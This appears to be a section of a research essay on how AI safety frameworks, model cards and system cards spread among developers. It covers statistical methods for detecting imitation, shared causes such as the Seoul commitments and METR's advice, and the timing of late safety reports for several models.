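exposure of developer i in month t = the sum over all other developers j of wᵢⱼ × Aⱼ(t − 1)

Aⱼ(t − 1) is 1 if developer j had adopted by the previous month and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢⱼ is how much attention developer i pays to j. Suppose a developer gives its main rival a weight of 0.7 and two smaller rivals weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Its exposure is 0.7 if only the main rival has adopted and 0.3 if only the two smaller ones have.

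The choice of weights determines which mechanism the model tests. Weights based on shared customers test for competition, weights based on similar size test whether companies copy those they resemble, and weights based on the number of employees who moved from j to i test whether safety staff carry practices with them. The data behind the weights should predate the adoptions, because a company that has just published a framework may then hire a rival's safety staff to carry it out.

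The researcher also has to choose whether to measure exposure as a count of adopters or as a share. According to *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks*, researchers usually use the share of a person's contacts who have already adopted. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) point out in *Persistent Policy Pathways* that with a share, peers that have not adopted make a state less likely to adopt, while with a count they have no influence. For AI a share may be more realistic, since a developer whose main rivals publish nothing can point to them as an excuse. With so few adoptions, though, some choice of weights will fit well by luck, so researchers should choose before looking at the results.

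### Pairs of developers

In the dyadic version of event history analysis, each row of data describes a pair of developers in a given month, one a possible receiver of the practice and the other a possible sender. The outcome is coded 1 if the receiver adopts something that the sender already had. This makes it easy to include the sender's characteristics and the relationship between the two developers in the model. Gilardi and Füglister trace the idea to Craig Volden's 2006 study of children's health insurance in US states, which found that states were more likely to move towards the policies of similar states and of successful ones.

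The method can produce false evidence of imitation. A receiver can only imitate a sender that has already adopted. Gilardi and Füglister explain that any trait common among early adopters will therefore seem to attract imitators, even if nobody is copying. For example, if the early publishers of safety frameworks all had large safety teams, the results would suggest that developers copy companies with large safety teams. Boehmke (2009) examines this ambiguity in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* and addresses it by removing the pairs in which the receiver has nothing to imitate.

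Analysing pairs also makes a small dataset look large. Twenty developers form 380 ordered pairs. If twelve of them adopt one after another, the second could have imitated one company, the third could have imitated two, and so on up to eleven for the twelfth. The data then contain 66 apparent imitations from only eleven decisions. Gilardi and Füglister suggest treating all rows with the same potential imitator as related when calculating the margin of error, though they call this a "quick fix".

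The dyadic approach works better for studying what frameworks contain than for studying whether a developer has one. Gilardi and Füglister note that the false-imitation problem is milder when a policy has many parts that change over time, because a state's policy can then move closer to one state's and further from another's. A developer's framework has separate provisions on thresholds, outside testing and pauses, so a revision can bring it closer to one rival's framework and further from another's.

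### Inferring who follows whom

All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance who might influence whom. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) instead estimates the connections from the dates on which websites report the same stories. One site may report a single story soon after another by chance, but if it does so for dozens of stories, it probably follows the other site, directly or through a third.

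Their algorithm, NetInf, needs many adoption sequences, each listing who adopted something and when. It assumes that every adopter after the first got the item from exactly one earlier adopter, and that transmission becomes less likely as the gap between two adoptions grows. NetInf starts with no ties, calculates how much each possible tie would improve the explanation of all the sequences together, and adds the best one. It repeats this until it reaches the number of ties the researcher chose. A tie improves the explanation little if existing ties already explain the same adoptions. So if B regularly follows A, and C follows B, NetInf is unlikely to add a tie from A to C.

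Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested NetInf on simulated data, where they knew the true network. In one example, it used 24 sequences to recover a network of 20 members and 23 ties with two errors. Across larger simulations, it needed about two transmissions per tie to work reliably. They measured accuracy at the break-even point, where the share of inferred ties that were real equals the share of real ties found. This was between 31% and 39% when the sequences had passed through only half of the true ties, and between 92% and 98% when they had passed through 99%.

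In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2015) applied the algorithm to 187 policies in US states. In the 2014 conference version, they estimated a separate network for each year from the preceding 35 years of adoptions. They set the window at 35 years and the number of ties at 300 by testing which values best predicted later adoptions. Only 10% to 20% of the ties connected neighbouring states. Florida ranked among the top five sources in nearly every five-year period, although earlier rankings of innovative states had put it 12th or 13th.

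To check the network, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for laws "modeled after" another state's. States that newspapers often named as models also tended to send more ties in the network, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of New York and California. They also took five existing models of adoption, including Berry and Berry's lottery model, and added a variable counting how many of a state's sources had already adopted the policy. This generally improved the models' fit, but they classified at most about 3% more cases correctly.

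The newspaper check is useful because NetInf does not account for the states' traits. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated states whose adoptions depended only on their own traits, the algorithm still inferred ties between them, in patterns that matched those traits. Two developers with similar products, customers and lawyers could appear tied for the same reason.

For AI developers there is an even more basic obstacle, which is the amount of data:

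| | US states | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible adopters | 50 | About 20 |
| Policies or practices | 187 | 3 |
| Adoptions | About 1,900 behind each yearly network | 36, if twelve developers adopt each practice |
| Possible directed ties | 2,450 | 380 |

*SPID* (Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues, 2020) introduced a database of 728 policies, so researchers on US states now have even more data. Three AI practices with twelve adopters each could contain at most 33 transmissions, because the first adopter of each practice has no earlier adopter to copy. At two transmissions per tie, a network of 23 ties would need about 46. Researchers could get more sequences by splitting frameworks into separate commitments, of which Zhu traced 710. But a developer usually publishes dozens of commitments on the same day as part of one decision, so independent evidence would grow far less than the number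 of sequences.

### Working with a dozen adoptions

Event history analysis needs less data than network inference, but a dozen adoptions is few even for this method. Mallinson and Jansa studied 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. They re-estimated the same model for each policy as they added later adoptions. The estimated effect of neighbours changed substantially while a model included fewer than about 20 adoptions, and occasionally switched from positive to negative. Statistical significance was erratic even with more adoptions. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the neighbour effect was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it at 48.

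This may be partly because early and late adopters respond to different things. In an early study, Mallinson and a colleague found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they updated the data. Mallinson and Jansa set no minimum number of adoptions, but they advise researchers to present early results as findings about early adopters only. This advice surely applies to safety frameworks, which have twelve adopters on METR's list.

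Several techniques can make small samples less misleading. One deals with *separation*, which occurs when a trait predicts adoption perfectly. Suppose all five developers with some trait have adopted and none of the five without it have. An ordinary logit model then has no finite estimate, because a larger coefficient always fits slightly better. David Firth's penalised likelihood, from 1993, solves this by maximising

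ln L(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|

where L is the likelihood, β stands for the coefficients and I is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data can determine them. The second term falls as the coefficients become extreme, and this keeps the estimates finite. In the simple case of five and five, the result is the same as adding half a developer to each group. The odds of adoption become 5.5 to 0.5 with the trait and 0.5 to 5.5 without it, a ratio of 121. A rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 2 to more than 7,000, so although the model now gives an answer, the answer is still very uncertain.

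Permutation tests avoid assumptions that hold only in large samples. The researcher shuffles the adoption dates among the developers thousands of times and checks how often chance alone produces a pattern as strong as the real one. Some cases are simple enough to calculate by hand. If twelve developers adopted three practices in random order, the probability that a particular developer came first in all three would be (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. The probability that any one of the twelve did so would be twelve times that, or 1 in 144. If one developer did come first in all three, that would therefore be fairly good evidence that it tends to lead. Coming first in at least two would be much weaker evidence, since some developer would do that by chance 24% of the time.

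The same method can test for peer influence. The researcher leaves each developer's peers as they are, shuffles the dates and estimates c again each time. This test assumes that every order is equally likely, which is unrealistic because a large, old company has more opportunities to be first than a new one. Shuffling only among similar companies solves this but leaves fewer possible orders. Four companies can be ordered in only 24 ways, so no result can have a probability below about 4%.

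Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which states which values of c were plausible beforehand. Suppose the data alone give an estimate of 1.5 for c, with a standard error of 1. Each prior adopter would then multiply the odds by about 4.5, which is hard to believe. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the estimate to 0.3, while a looser prior, with a standard deviation of 1, reduces it only to 0.75. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the prior, researchers should report the results under several priors. They can also estimate all three practices in one model, with a separate starting level for each and a shared c. Mallinson and Jansa favour this kind of partial pooling for state policies. For AI, it would triple the number of adoptions used to estimate c, but only by assuming that peers matter as much for a practice that takes little effort, like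 a model card, as for one that takes a lot, like a framework.

The standard Granger test is a poor choice for analysing adoption dates. Economists use it to see whether the past values of one series, such as interest rates, help to predict another, such as inflation, better than the second series' own past does. It works when both series rise and fall many times, but an adoption series is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, so each series changes only once. Recording adoption daily instead of monthly adds thousands of rows but no new events. The usual version of the test also assumes that each series fluctuates around a stable level, and a permanent step from zero to one does not. Even a significant result may reflect little more than the fact that the leader went first. Granger tests are better suited to quantities that developers report repeatedly, such as the number of dangerous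 capability tests in each system card, provided there are enough cards to form a long series.

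## Telling imitation from shared causes

Adoptions can follow one another in a regular order even if no adopter pays attention to the others. The sociologist Max Weber described people on a street putting up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, reacting to the rain and not to each other. Some people feel the first drops sooner or mind getting wet more, so the umbrellas go up one by one. A researcher who recorded only the umbrellas could mistakenly identify a leader and followers, and calculate a median lag.

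### Pressures that developers share

A common deadline leads companies to adopt a practice at about the same time. Companies announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and all twelve on METR's list had been published by March of that year. If the two counts cover the same companies, at least seven published within about three months, around the Seoul deadline, which leaves at most four of Anthropic's eleven followers whose timing the deadline cannot explain. OpenAI, the earliest follower, had another prompt. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies on what it called responsible capability scaling, and OpenAI published its first framework that December.

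Similar companies may also reach the same problem at different times. A company doesn't need a policy on biological weapons until its models are good at biology, and companies with stronger models get there first. Steady improvement in models could therefore produce the S-shaped adoption curve that many people take as a sign of contagion. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) gives the example of a product whose price falls steadily while the highest prices that buyers will pay are distributed in a bell curve. Sales start slowly, speed up and then tail off, though no buyer influences another. If capability alone explained adoption, each company would adopt at about the same level of capability. Magic is evidence against this, because it published a safety policy before Meta, whose models were probably stronger.

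Companies may also adopt a practice before any law requires it because they expect that one will. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as written partly in the spirit of "emerging government policy", so this motive may have affected even the first adopter. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky argued that companies' voluntary "if-then commitments", which tie safeguards to capabilities, could serve as prototypes for regulation.

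### METR as a shared source

The most awkward alternative to imitation is that developers shared an adviser. METR writes that it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, reports that METR staff had been consulting with several parties on such policies. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework and said that this had inspired its own approach. So although Anthropic was the first developer to adopt such a policy, it was following ARC Evals.

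METR has also worked with many of the later adopters. Its website lists past partnerships to pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, five of the twelve companies with frameworks. The website gives no dates, and piloting an assessment is not the same as helping to write a policy. METR also provides technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so METR's advice and pressure from regulators are not fully separate causes.

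Even close observers had trouble keeping the two sources apart. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 blog post, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complaining that people were conflating Anthropic's actual policy with the ideal version ARC Evals had in mind. Anyone at a rival company who read about responsible scaling that autumn probably came across both at once.

Unlike a deadline, METR can carry a practice from one company to another. Suppose its staff learned how to write a workable framework while working with Anthropic, then explained this to Meta. The practice would have spread from Anthropic to Meta through METR. But if METR would have given Meta the same advice without ever working with Anthropic, Anthropic's adoption made no difference, even though the adoption dates would be the same.

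### What Anthropic intended

Anthropic wanted others to follow its example. In its 2023 announcement, it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration" to policymakers, nonprofits and other companies, and when it updated the policy a year later, it hoped the policy would be a prototype for companies that wanted similar frameworks. The usual evidence that others did follow Anthropic is that OpenAI published three months after it and Google DeepMind eight months after. But Google DeepMind also published only days before the Seoul summit.

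Rivals' own explanations would be better evidence, but the passages that METR quotes from their frameworks do not provide any. In the passages on capability thresholds and biological weapons, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their own rules and do not mention Anthropic. This omission is weak evidence against imitation, because METR picked the passages to compare rules, not acknowledgements, and companies rarely like to credit a competitor. Anthropic's opinion should not count for much either, because it has an interest in believing that it influenced its rivals. Interviews with the people who drafted the other frameworks, or internal documents from the time, would be far more informative.

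### Why more dates would not settle it

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) distinguishes *endogenous effects*, in which people behave in some way because others in their group do, from *correlated effects*, in which they behave alike because they have similar traits or surroundings. He calls the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem. Someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Observing more people doesn't help, because both kinds of effect can produce the same behaviour.

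A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working paper behind his well-known 1993 article, shows why. Let y be the number of safety practices a developer has, ȳ the average number in its group of peers, and z the capability of its models:

y = βȳ + γz

Here β is the strength of influence and γ is the effect of capability. Suppose every developer in one group has a capability of 3 and six practices, and every developer in another has a capability of 5 and ten practices. With no influence (β = 0 and γ = 2), the equation gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 5 = 10. With strong influence (β = 0.5 and γ = 1), it gives 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6 and 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. Both pairs of values fit the data perfectly. In general, the data determine only γ/(1 − β), which is 2 in both cases.

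The problem is easier to solve if capability varies both within groups and between them. Comparing developers in the same group then reveals γ, and comparing groups reveals β, provided that the groups differ in nothing else that matters. But the researcher must already know whom each developer regards as a peer, which Manski proves cannot be worked out from behaviour alone. The NetInf algorithm cannot test whether there was any influence, because it assumes there was.

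Dates rule out some explanations. The publication of Meta's framework cannot have caused Anthropic's earlier one, although a company can act early because it expects a rival to act. But both companies could still have been responding to a shared cause.

Adding data on who pays attention to whom usually isn't enough to tell imitation from shared causes, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. In their example, two friends, Joey and Ian, both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

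The shared taste for thrills is the hardest case to detect. Joey's jump is a clue to his character and, because people befriend others like themselves, to Ian's character, which affects whether Ian jumps. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never saw it. Accounting for Ian's past behaviour doesn't remove the link, and accounting for measured traits removes it only if they capture everything relevant to either the friendship or the jumping. OpenAI and Anthropic are like Joey and Ian, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The two companies may both pay attention to each other and adopt similar practices because the people who built them had similar worries.

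Some researchers have tried to separate imitation from shared causes by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, while a shared cause should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument with 5,000 simulations of 400 people who never influenced each other. The estimated effect was still larger in the expected direction in about 77% of the simulations, compared with about 50% for an unbiased test. So the fact that small developers watch Anthropic more closely than Anthropic watches them is not enough to show that they imitate it.

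Imitation can also be mistaken for a shared cause. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people random initial choices and had them copy their neighbours, who tended to be of the same social type. Social type came to predict people's choices even though it had no effect on those choices, and the correlation reversed during a single run. If large American developers copy one another, size and nationality may look like causes of adoption when they only indicate who copies whom.

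*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes similarity of this kind from *environmental confounding*, where connected people share the same surroundings. A shared summit deadline is an example of environmental confounding, and is usually easier to account for than founders' worries because the summit has a date.

### Independent learners

These problems matter more because learning from others does not leave a distinctive pattern. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares governments that learn from each other with governments that learn only from their own experience. Each government knows how liberal or conservative a new policy is but not how well it works. It can try the policy, see the result and then keep or drop it. Governments with similar politics try similar policies and keep the ones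 that work, so effective policies cluster among similar governments even if none of them learns from the others. Volden and colleagues conclude that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have arisen this way.

Learning from others affects who experiments. Trying an unproven policy is risky, so a government that can watch its neighbours has a reason to let them go first. Among developers, that would mean companies waiting to see whether a rival's evaluations proved useful. A company that is waiting is very hard to tell from one that is not interested. Gilardi (2010) thinks Volden and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the evidence that governments learn from one another, but agrees that researchers have found it hard to say why policies spread.

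Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states that chose repeatedly between two policies, one of which worked better. Clusters of states with the same policy were not, on their own, a reliable sign of diffusion. States that learned from their neighbours stood out by reversing their own decisions more often, even under a stable government. His real examples include Bavaria, where the same governing coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them.

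A developer that drops a practice soon after its rivals do might be a similar case. But in Adam's model, states that learn from others respond to their neighbours' experience through an extra exponent greater than one, which magnifies every difference and may cause some of the additional reversals. A developer can also reverse a decision because it got a new chief executive or ran short of money.

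### Doctors, colleagues and advertising

*Medical Innovation*, a 1966 book by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, is the best-known study in which a shared cause was mistaken for influence. It traced the adoption of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors in four small Illinois cities in the 1950s, and became a standard example of a new practice spreading through personal contact. The researchers had prescription records for 125 general practitioners, and had asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medicine and up to three whose advice they sought.

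Van den Bulte and Lilien suspected that the original study had overlooked marketing by the drug's manufacturers. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. Its sales representatives also visited frequently. Doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's verdict, because the drug resembled antibiotics they already used and had fewer side effects.

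Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed 17 months of data on 121 of the doctors, 105 of whom adopted the drug in that period. They used a monthly hazard model that included each doctor's professional age, journal subscriptions, scientific interests and hospital position. They measured exposure to earlier adopters in four ways, two based on the doctors' named contacts and two on *structural equivalence*, which gives more weight to colleagues with the same contacts because such doctors may compete for status.

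Then they added advertising. They counted the drug's advertising pages in three medical magazines, keeping Lederle's separate from its competitors', and assumed that the effect of an advertisement faded by 25% a month:

M(t) = m(t) + 0.75 × M(t − 1)

Here m(t) is the month's new advertising and M(t) is the accumulated stock. Ten pages of advertising count as 10 in the month they appear, 7.5 the next month and about 5.6 the month after. The leading medical journal is missing from the count because librarians had removed its advertisements before binding the issues.

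The table converts their coefficients into odds. Each figure compares a doctor whose relevant colleagues had all adopted with one whose colleagues had not.

| Measure of exposure | Odds ratio without advertising | Odds ratio with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts, new measure | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Named contacts, earlier measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Structural equivalence, new measure | 2.7 | 0.6 |
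| Structural equivalence, earlier measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All four contagion effects were statistically significant when the models left out advertising, though one was significant only at the 10% level. None was significant when the models included it. In the model without any contagion, raising the stock of Lederle's advertising from zero to its peak multiplied the odds of adoption by about 3.5. The earlier analyses were wrong because adoptions and advertising grew together. The correlation between exposure and Lederle's advertising was between 0.68 and 0.80.

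This does not prove that colleagues had no influence. An odds ratio of 1.7 is sizeable, even if it is not statistically significant. When researchers asked the doctors where they had learned about the drug, 52% named sales representatives as their first source and only 10% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source before adoption, at 28%. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that advertising may make doctors aware of a drug while colleagues help to persuade them, and that a single-stage model could miss the influence of colleagues.

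Contagion sometimes persists under this kind of test. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), a later study that Van den Bulte also worked on, found contagion even after controlling for marketing. The strength of that contagion depended partly on how heavily earlier adopters used the product. If safety practices spread the same way, a company that visibly acts on its framework should influence others more than one that only publishes it.

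METR actively promotes safety frameworks, which makes it the closest equivalent to Lederle in their spread. A similar test would need a monthly record of METR's contacts with each developer. No such record is public, but METR could compile one from its own files. Because it would cover each company separately, a researcher could compare developers that METR had advised with others in the same month. The advertising data did not allow this kind of comparison. Every doctor in the reanalysis had the same advertising figure in a given month, so the variable worked much like a time trend.

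### Borrowed wording

The wording of documents, as well as their dates, can be evidence of imitation. Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later one uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft's framework rates each "tracked capability" as low, medium, high or critical risk. OpenAI's first framework, as METR quotes it, has "Tracked Risk Categories" with the same four levels. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so borrowing is likely. The four levels are weak evidence on their own, because computer security experts have long used the same scale to rate software flaws, but "tracked" is a less obvious choice.

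The source of other similarities is harder to determine. By March 2025 Anthropic was judging whether a model helped with weapons by comparing it with the online resources of 2023. A later version of OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or it may have reached it independently, since today's internet includes other AI models, which complicates the comparison for any developer. Magic lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its concerns. METR's researchers introduced that term in 2023, so its use suggests METR's influence at least as much as Anthropic's.

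Shared structure is even weaker evidence of imitation. METR found that later frameworks generally had the same components as the first three, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. But METR had taken its list of components from those three frameworks, and the Seoul commitments call for several of the same components.

A proper study of text reuse would split every version of each company's framework into short runs of words and delete the runs that also occur in METR's proposal, the Seoul commitments or relevant laws. It would then check whose remaining phrases appear later in another company's framework. The versions that Zhu collected would be enough to start. Explicit citations are easier to count but depend on a company's willingness to name a rival. Either kind of evidence could show that a drafter had read another company's framework, but not that the company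 would otherwise have had no framework, because a drafter with a deadline will naturally look at what already exists.

### Staff moves, outsiders and placebos

People who change companies can bring a practice with them, and public profiles often date their moves to within a month. A move can help explain an adoption only if it came first. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, when both companies already had frameworks, so his move cannot explain either one. Even an earlier move is ambiguous, because a company that has already decided to write a framework may hire someone to write it. Moves made for unrelated reasons are more useful evidence, but when Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft for such reasons, Inflection had no framework for them to bring. With so few adoptions, staff moves can show little more than that a practice could have spread this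 way.

Companies that a deadline doesn't cover are a better test of its effect. Twelve of the twenty companies with Seoul commitments have adopted frameworks, while none of the five developers in Wan and colleagues' index without commitments has. The commitments may have caused adoption, but companies keener to adopt frameworks were also more likely to sign. Magic was not among the original sixteen signatories, and it published its framework seven months before the deadline. The deadline therefore can't explain its timing, which could be due to METR's work as easily as Anthropic's.

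A placebo test applies the same analysis to something that cannot have spread by the supposed route. If closeness to Anthropic predicts the adoption of practices that Anthropic never had, the analysis is detecting similarity rather than influence. Shalizi and Thomas mention a related design that uses a third person who resembles the others but could not have influenced the outcome. For developers, the easiest version is to test whether a rival's *future* adoptions predict a company's adoption today, which they should not do unless the company anticipated them. Placebo practices are harder to find. The transparency index covers many subjects besides safety, but the researchers who publish it publicly press companies to improve on all of them.

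Experiments can separate imitation from shared causes by controlling who hears about whom. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* describes two experiments in which US municipal officials read about other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies and could ask to learn more. Officials who disliked a policy on ideological grounds were less willing to learn about it, unless the text stressed its success or its adoption by members of their own party. Researchers could run a similar experiment with policy staff at AI companies, varying whether a practice was attributed to Anthropic, METR or a government. They would learn what makes staff curious about a practice, but not necessarily what makes a company adopt it.

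Each explanation makes somewhat different predictions, and the record for safety frameworks bears on all of them:

| Explanation | Prediction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | Companies that follow Anthropic closely adopt sooner than others in the same month | OpenAI was the first follower but also had a government request |
| Common deadline | Adoptions bunch around the date | At least seven of eleven followers published in early 2025 |
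| Common adviser | Adoption follows contact with METR | Five adopters have worked with METR, on unlisted dates |
| Same problem at different times | Companies adopt at similar levels of capability | Magic published before Meta |
| Anticipated law | Companies within a law's reach adopt as it becomes likelier to pass | All twelve published before SB 53 passed, which would also be true if the law played no part |

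Manski recommends starting with what the data show without any assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time. Without assumptions, Anthropic's example could have been decisive for anywhere from zero to all eleven of its followers. If the companies that published around the Seoul deadline would have done so anyway, the maximum falls to four. That assumption is debatable, because without Anthropic's policy there might have been no promise at Seoul to publish. No similar assumption raises the minimum above zero. That would take good evidence from inside at least one of the other companies.

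## Model cards and system cards

Companies rarely say whose safety framework they imitated. The first model cards are easier to trace because the companies that published them named the paper they followed.

### A proposal of one to two pages

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) went online in October and was presented at a conference the following January. The proposal was a response to products like commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that such systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that the errors disproportionately affected groups such as darker-skinned women. Customers could not have learned this from any documentation they received.

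Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a short record, called a model card, of who made it, which uses the developer intended or ruled out, and how well it worked. They most emphasized testing the model on separate groups of people and combinations of groups, since a good average can hide bad results for, say, older women. Their two sample cards describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They asked for little that a company would mind revealing, since they accepted that some developers could not describe their training data and did not require anyone to disclose proprietary techniques. They also expected developers to benefit, because buyers could compare documented models and pick the one that suited them.

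OpenAI was among the first companies to publish a model card. Its *GPT-2 model card* (2019), originally dated August 2019 and revised that November, credits Mitchell and colleagues in its opening lines. OpenAI warned in the card that GPT-2 does not distinguish fact from fiction, and admitted that it was hard to know which testing procedures would reveal what the model could do. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) announced Google Cloud's first model cards on 21 November 2019, for the face detection and object detection features of an image-recognition service.

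OpenAI published a model card about three months before Google Cloud did, although most of the researchers who proposed model cards worked at Google. Both companies credited the researchers' paper, and Google's announcement does not mention OpenAI, so each probably took the idea from the paper independently. This is good evidence that the practice spread from a paper to two companies, but not that it spread from one developer to another. In 2020, Google released a toolkit that made it easier for others to produce cards.

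OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, beginning with the smallest version in February 2019. The model card came up to six months after that first version, which is late by today's standards.

### From models to systems

A model's behaviour depends partly on the product around it. Meta's post *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (23 February 2022) introduced a format for describing the whole product. The pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Instagram's Equity team had already introduced model cards at Instagram, but people Meta consulted stressed that a model's outputs may feed into other models or lead to decisions about users.

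About six weeks after Meta's post, OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator it began previewing in April 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, credits "the concepts of model cards and system cards" as inspiration in a footnote. OpenAI had probably read Meta's post by then. It is less clear that the post caused the DALL·E 2 card, since OpenAI had been publishing model cards for years and six weeks is a short time to notice an idea and carry it out.

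The system card for GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight documents from four companies and credits the GPT-4 card with helping to establish the modern genre. In it, OpenAI described the dangers it had found and what it had changed before release, and acknowledged that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2019 model card template, by contrast, includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

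Companies still use different names for these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards. Google DeepMind published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta called its document for Muse Spark a Safety & Preparedness Report. A researcher who searched for "system card" would miss the Google DeepMind and Meta documents, even though Meta introduced the term.

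### First cards and what they hide

The table lists, for each of five developers, what appears to be the earliest card it published for one of its own large language models. The dates come from the developers' papers and announcements, and the lags are calculated from those dates.

| Developer | Model | Date of card | Lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | August 2019 | – |
| Google DeepMind (then DeepMind) | Gopher | December 2021 | 28 months |
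| Meta | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 33 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 47 months |
| xAI | Grok-1 | November 2023 | 51 months |

Anthropic and xAI adopted cards latest by calendar date, but they also started releasing models later. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, so it could have published a card during only about four months of its 47-month delay. xAI published a card with its first model. Meta had less of an excuse, because it had released well-known language models since 2019.

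The documents counted in the table also differ greatly. DeepMind and Meta put their cards in appendices to long research papers, while xAI's was a short table. A developer that publishes one card may not publish one for its next model. After Grok-1, xAI released Grok 2 and Grok 3 without cards, and Grok 4's card came late.

Adoption of model cards is therefore better measured as a rate: the share of a developer's flagship releases that have a report on the day of release. Of xAI's first four whole-numbered models, one had a report on the day of release and another got one later. A rate also gives researchers more data than a single adoption date, because each release shows whether the developer published a report. These data points are not fully independent, however, and nine cards in a row from the same team at OpenAI should be treated as closer to one decision than to nine.

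To calculate a rate, someone has to decide what counts as a flagship release, and companies have an interest in the answer.

### Late and missing reports

In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public releases. Three releases in 2025 became the best-known tests of that norm, although xAI, which made one of them, was not an original signatory. An earlier OpenAI release also tested the norm.

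| Model | Release | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some test results on 14 May 2025 | 30 days to the results |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. The excuse was weak because Google opened the model to free users within days. Google published the card about two months before general availability, which suggests that criticism sped it up. Outside experts then complained that the card was sparse and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open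 letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 would get no system card because it was not a frontier model. This was a better argument than Google's. GPT-4.1 was a strong coding model, but OpenAI had already documented models that reasoned better, so it was less likely to bring a new danger. However, only OpenAI could check this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was among those who objected to the decision. A month later OpenAI opened a web page for safety test results and included GPT-4.1, but the page presents scores with far less explanation than a system card.

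Google and OpenAI were both arguing about which models count as flagship releases. If experimental models and models below the frontier don't count, neither company missed a card. An outsider should define the term before checking for cards. One possible rule, which would include both models, is to count every model that a developer offers to the public and describes as its best for some major use.

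xAI offered no comparable explanation for Grok 4. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, one at Anthropic, criticised the company publicly in mid-July, and xAI published the card about five weeks later, with the same date as its revised safety framework. This looks like the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. However, European rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, so the researchers' complaints were not the only pressure on xAI.

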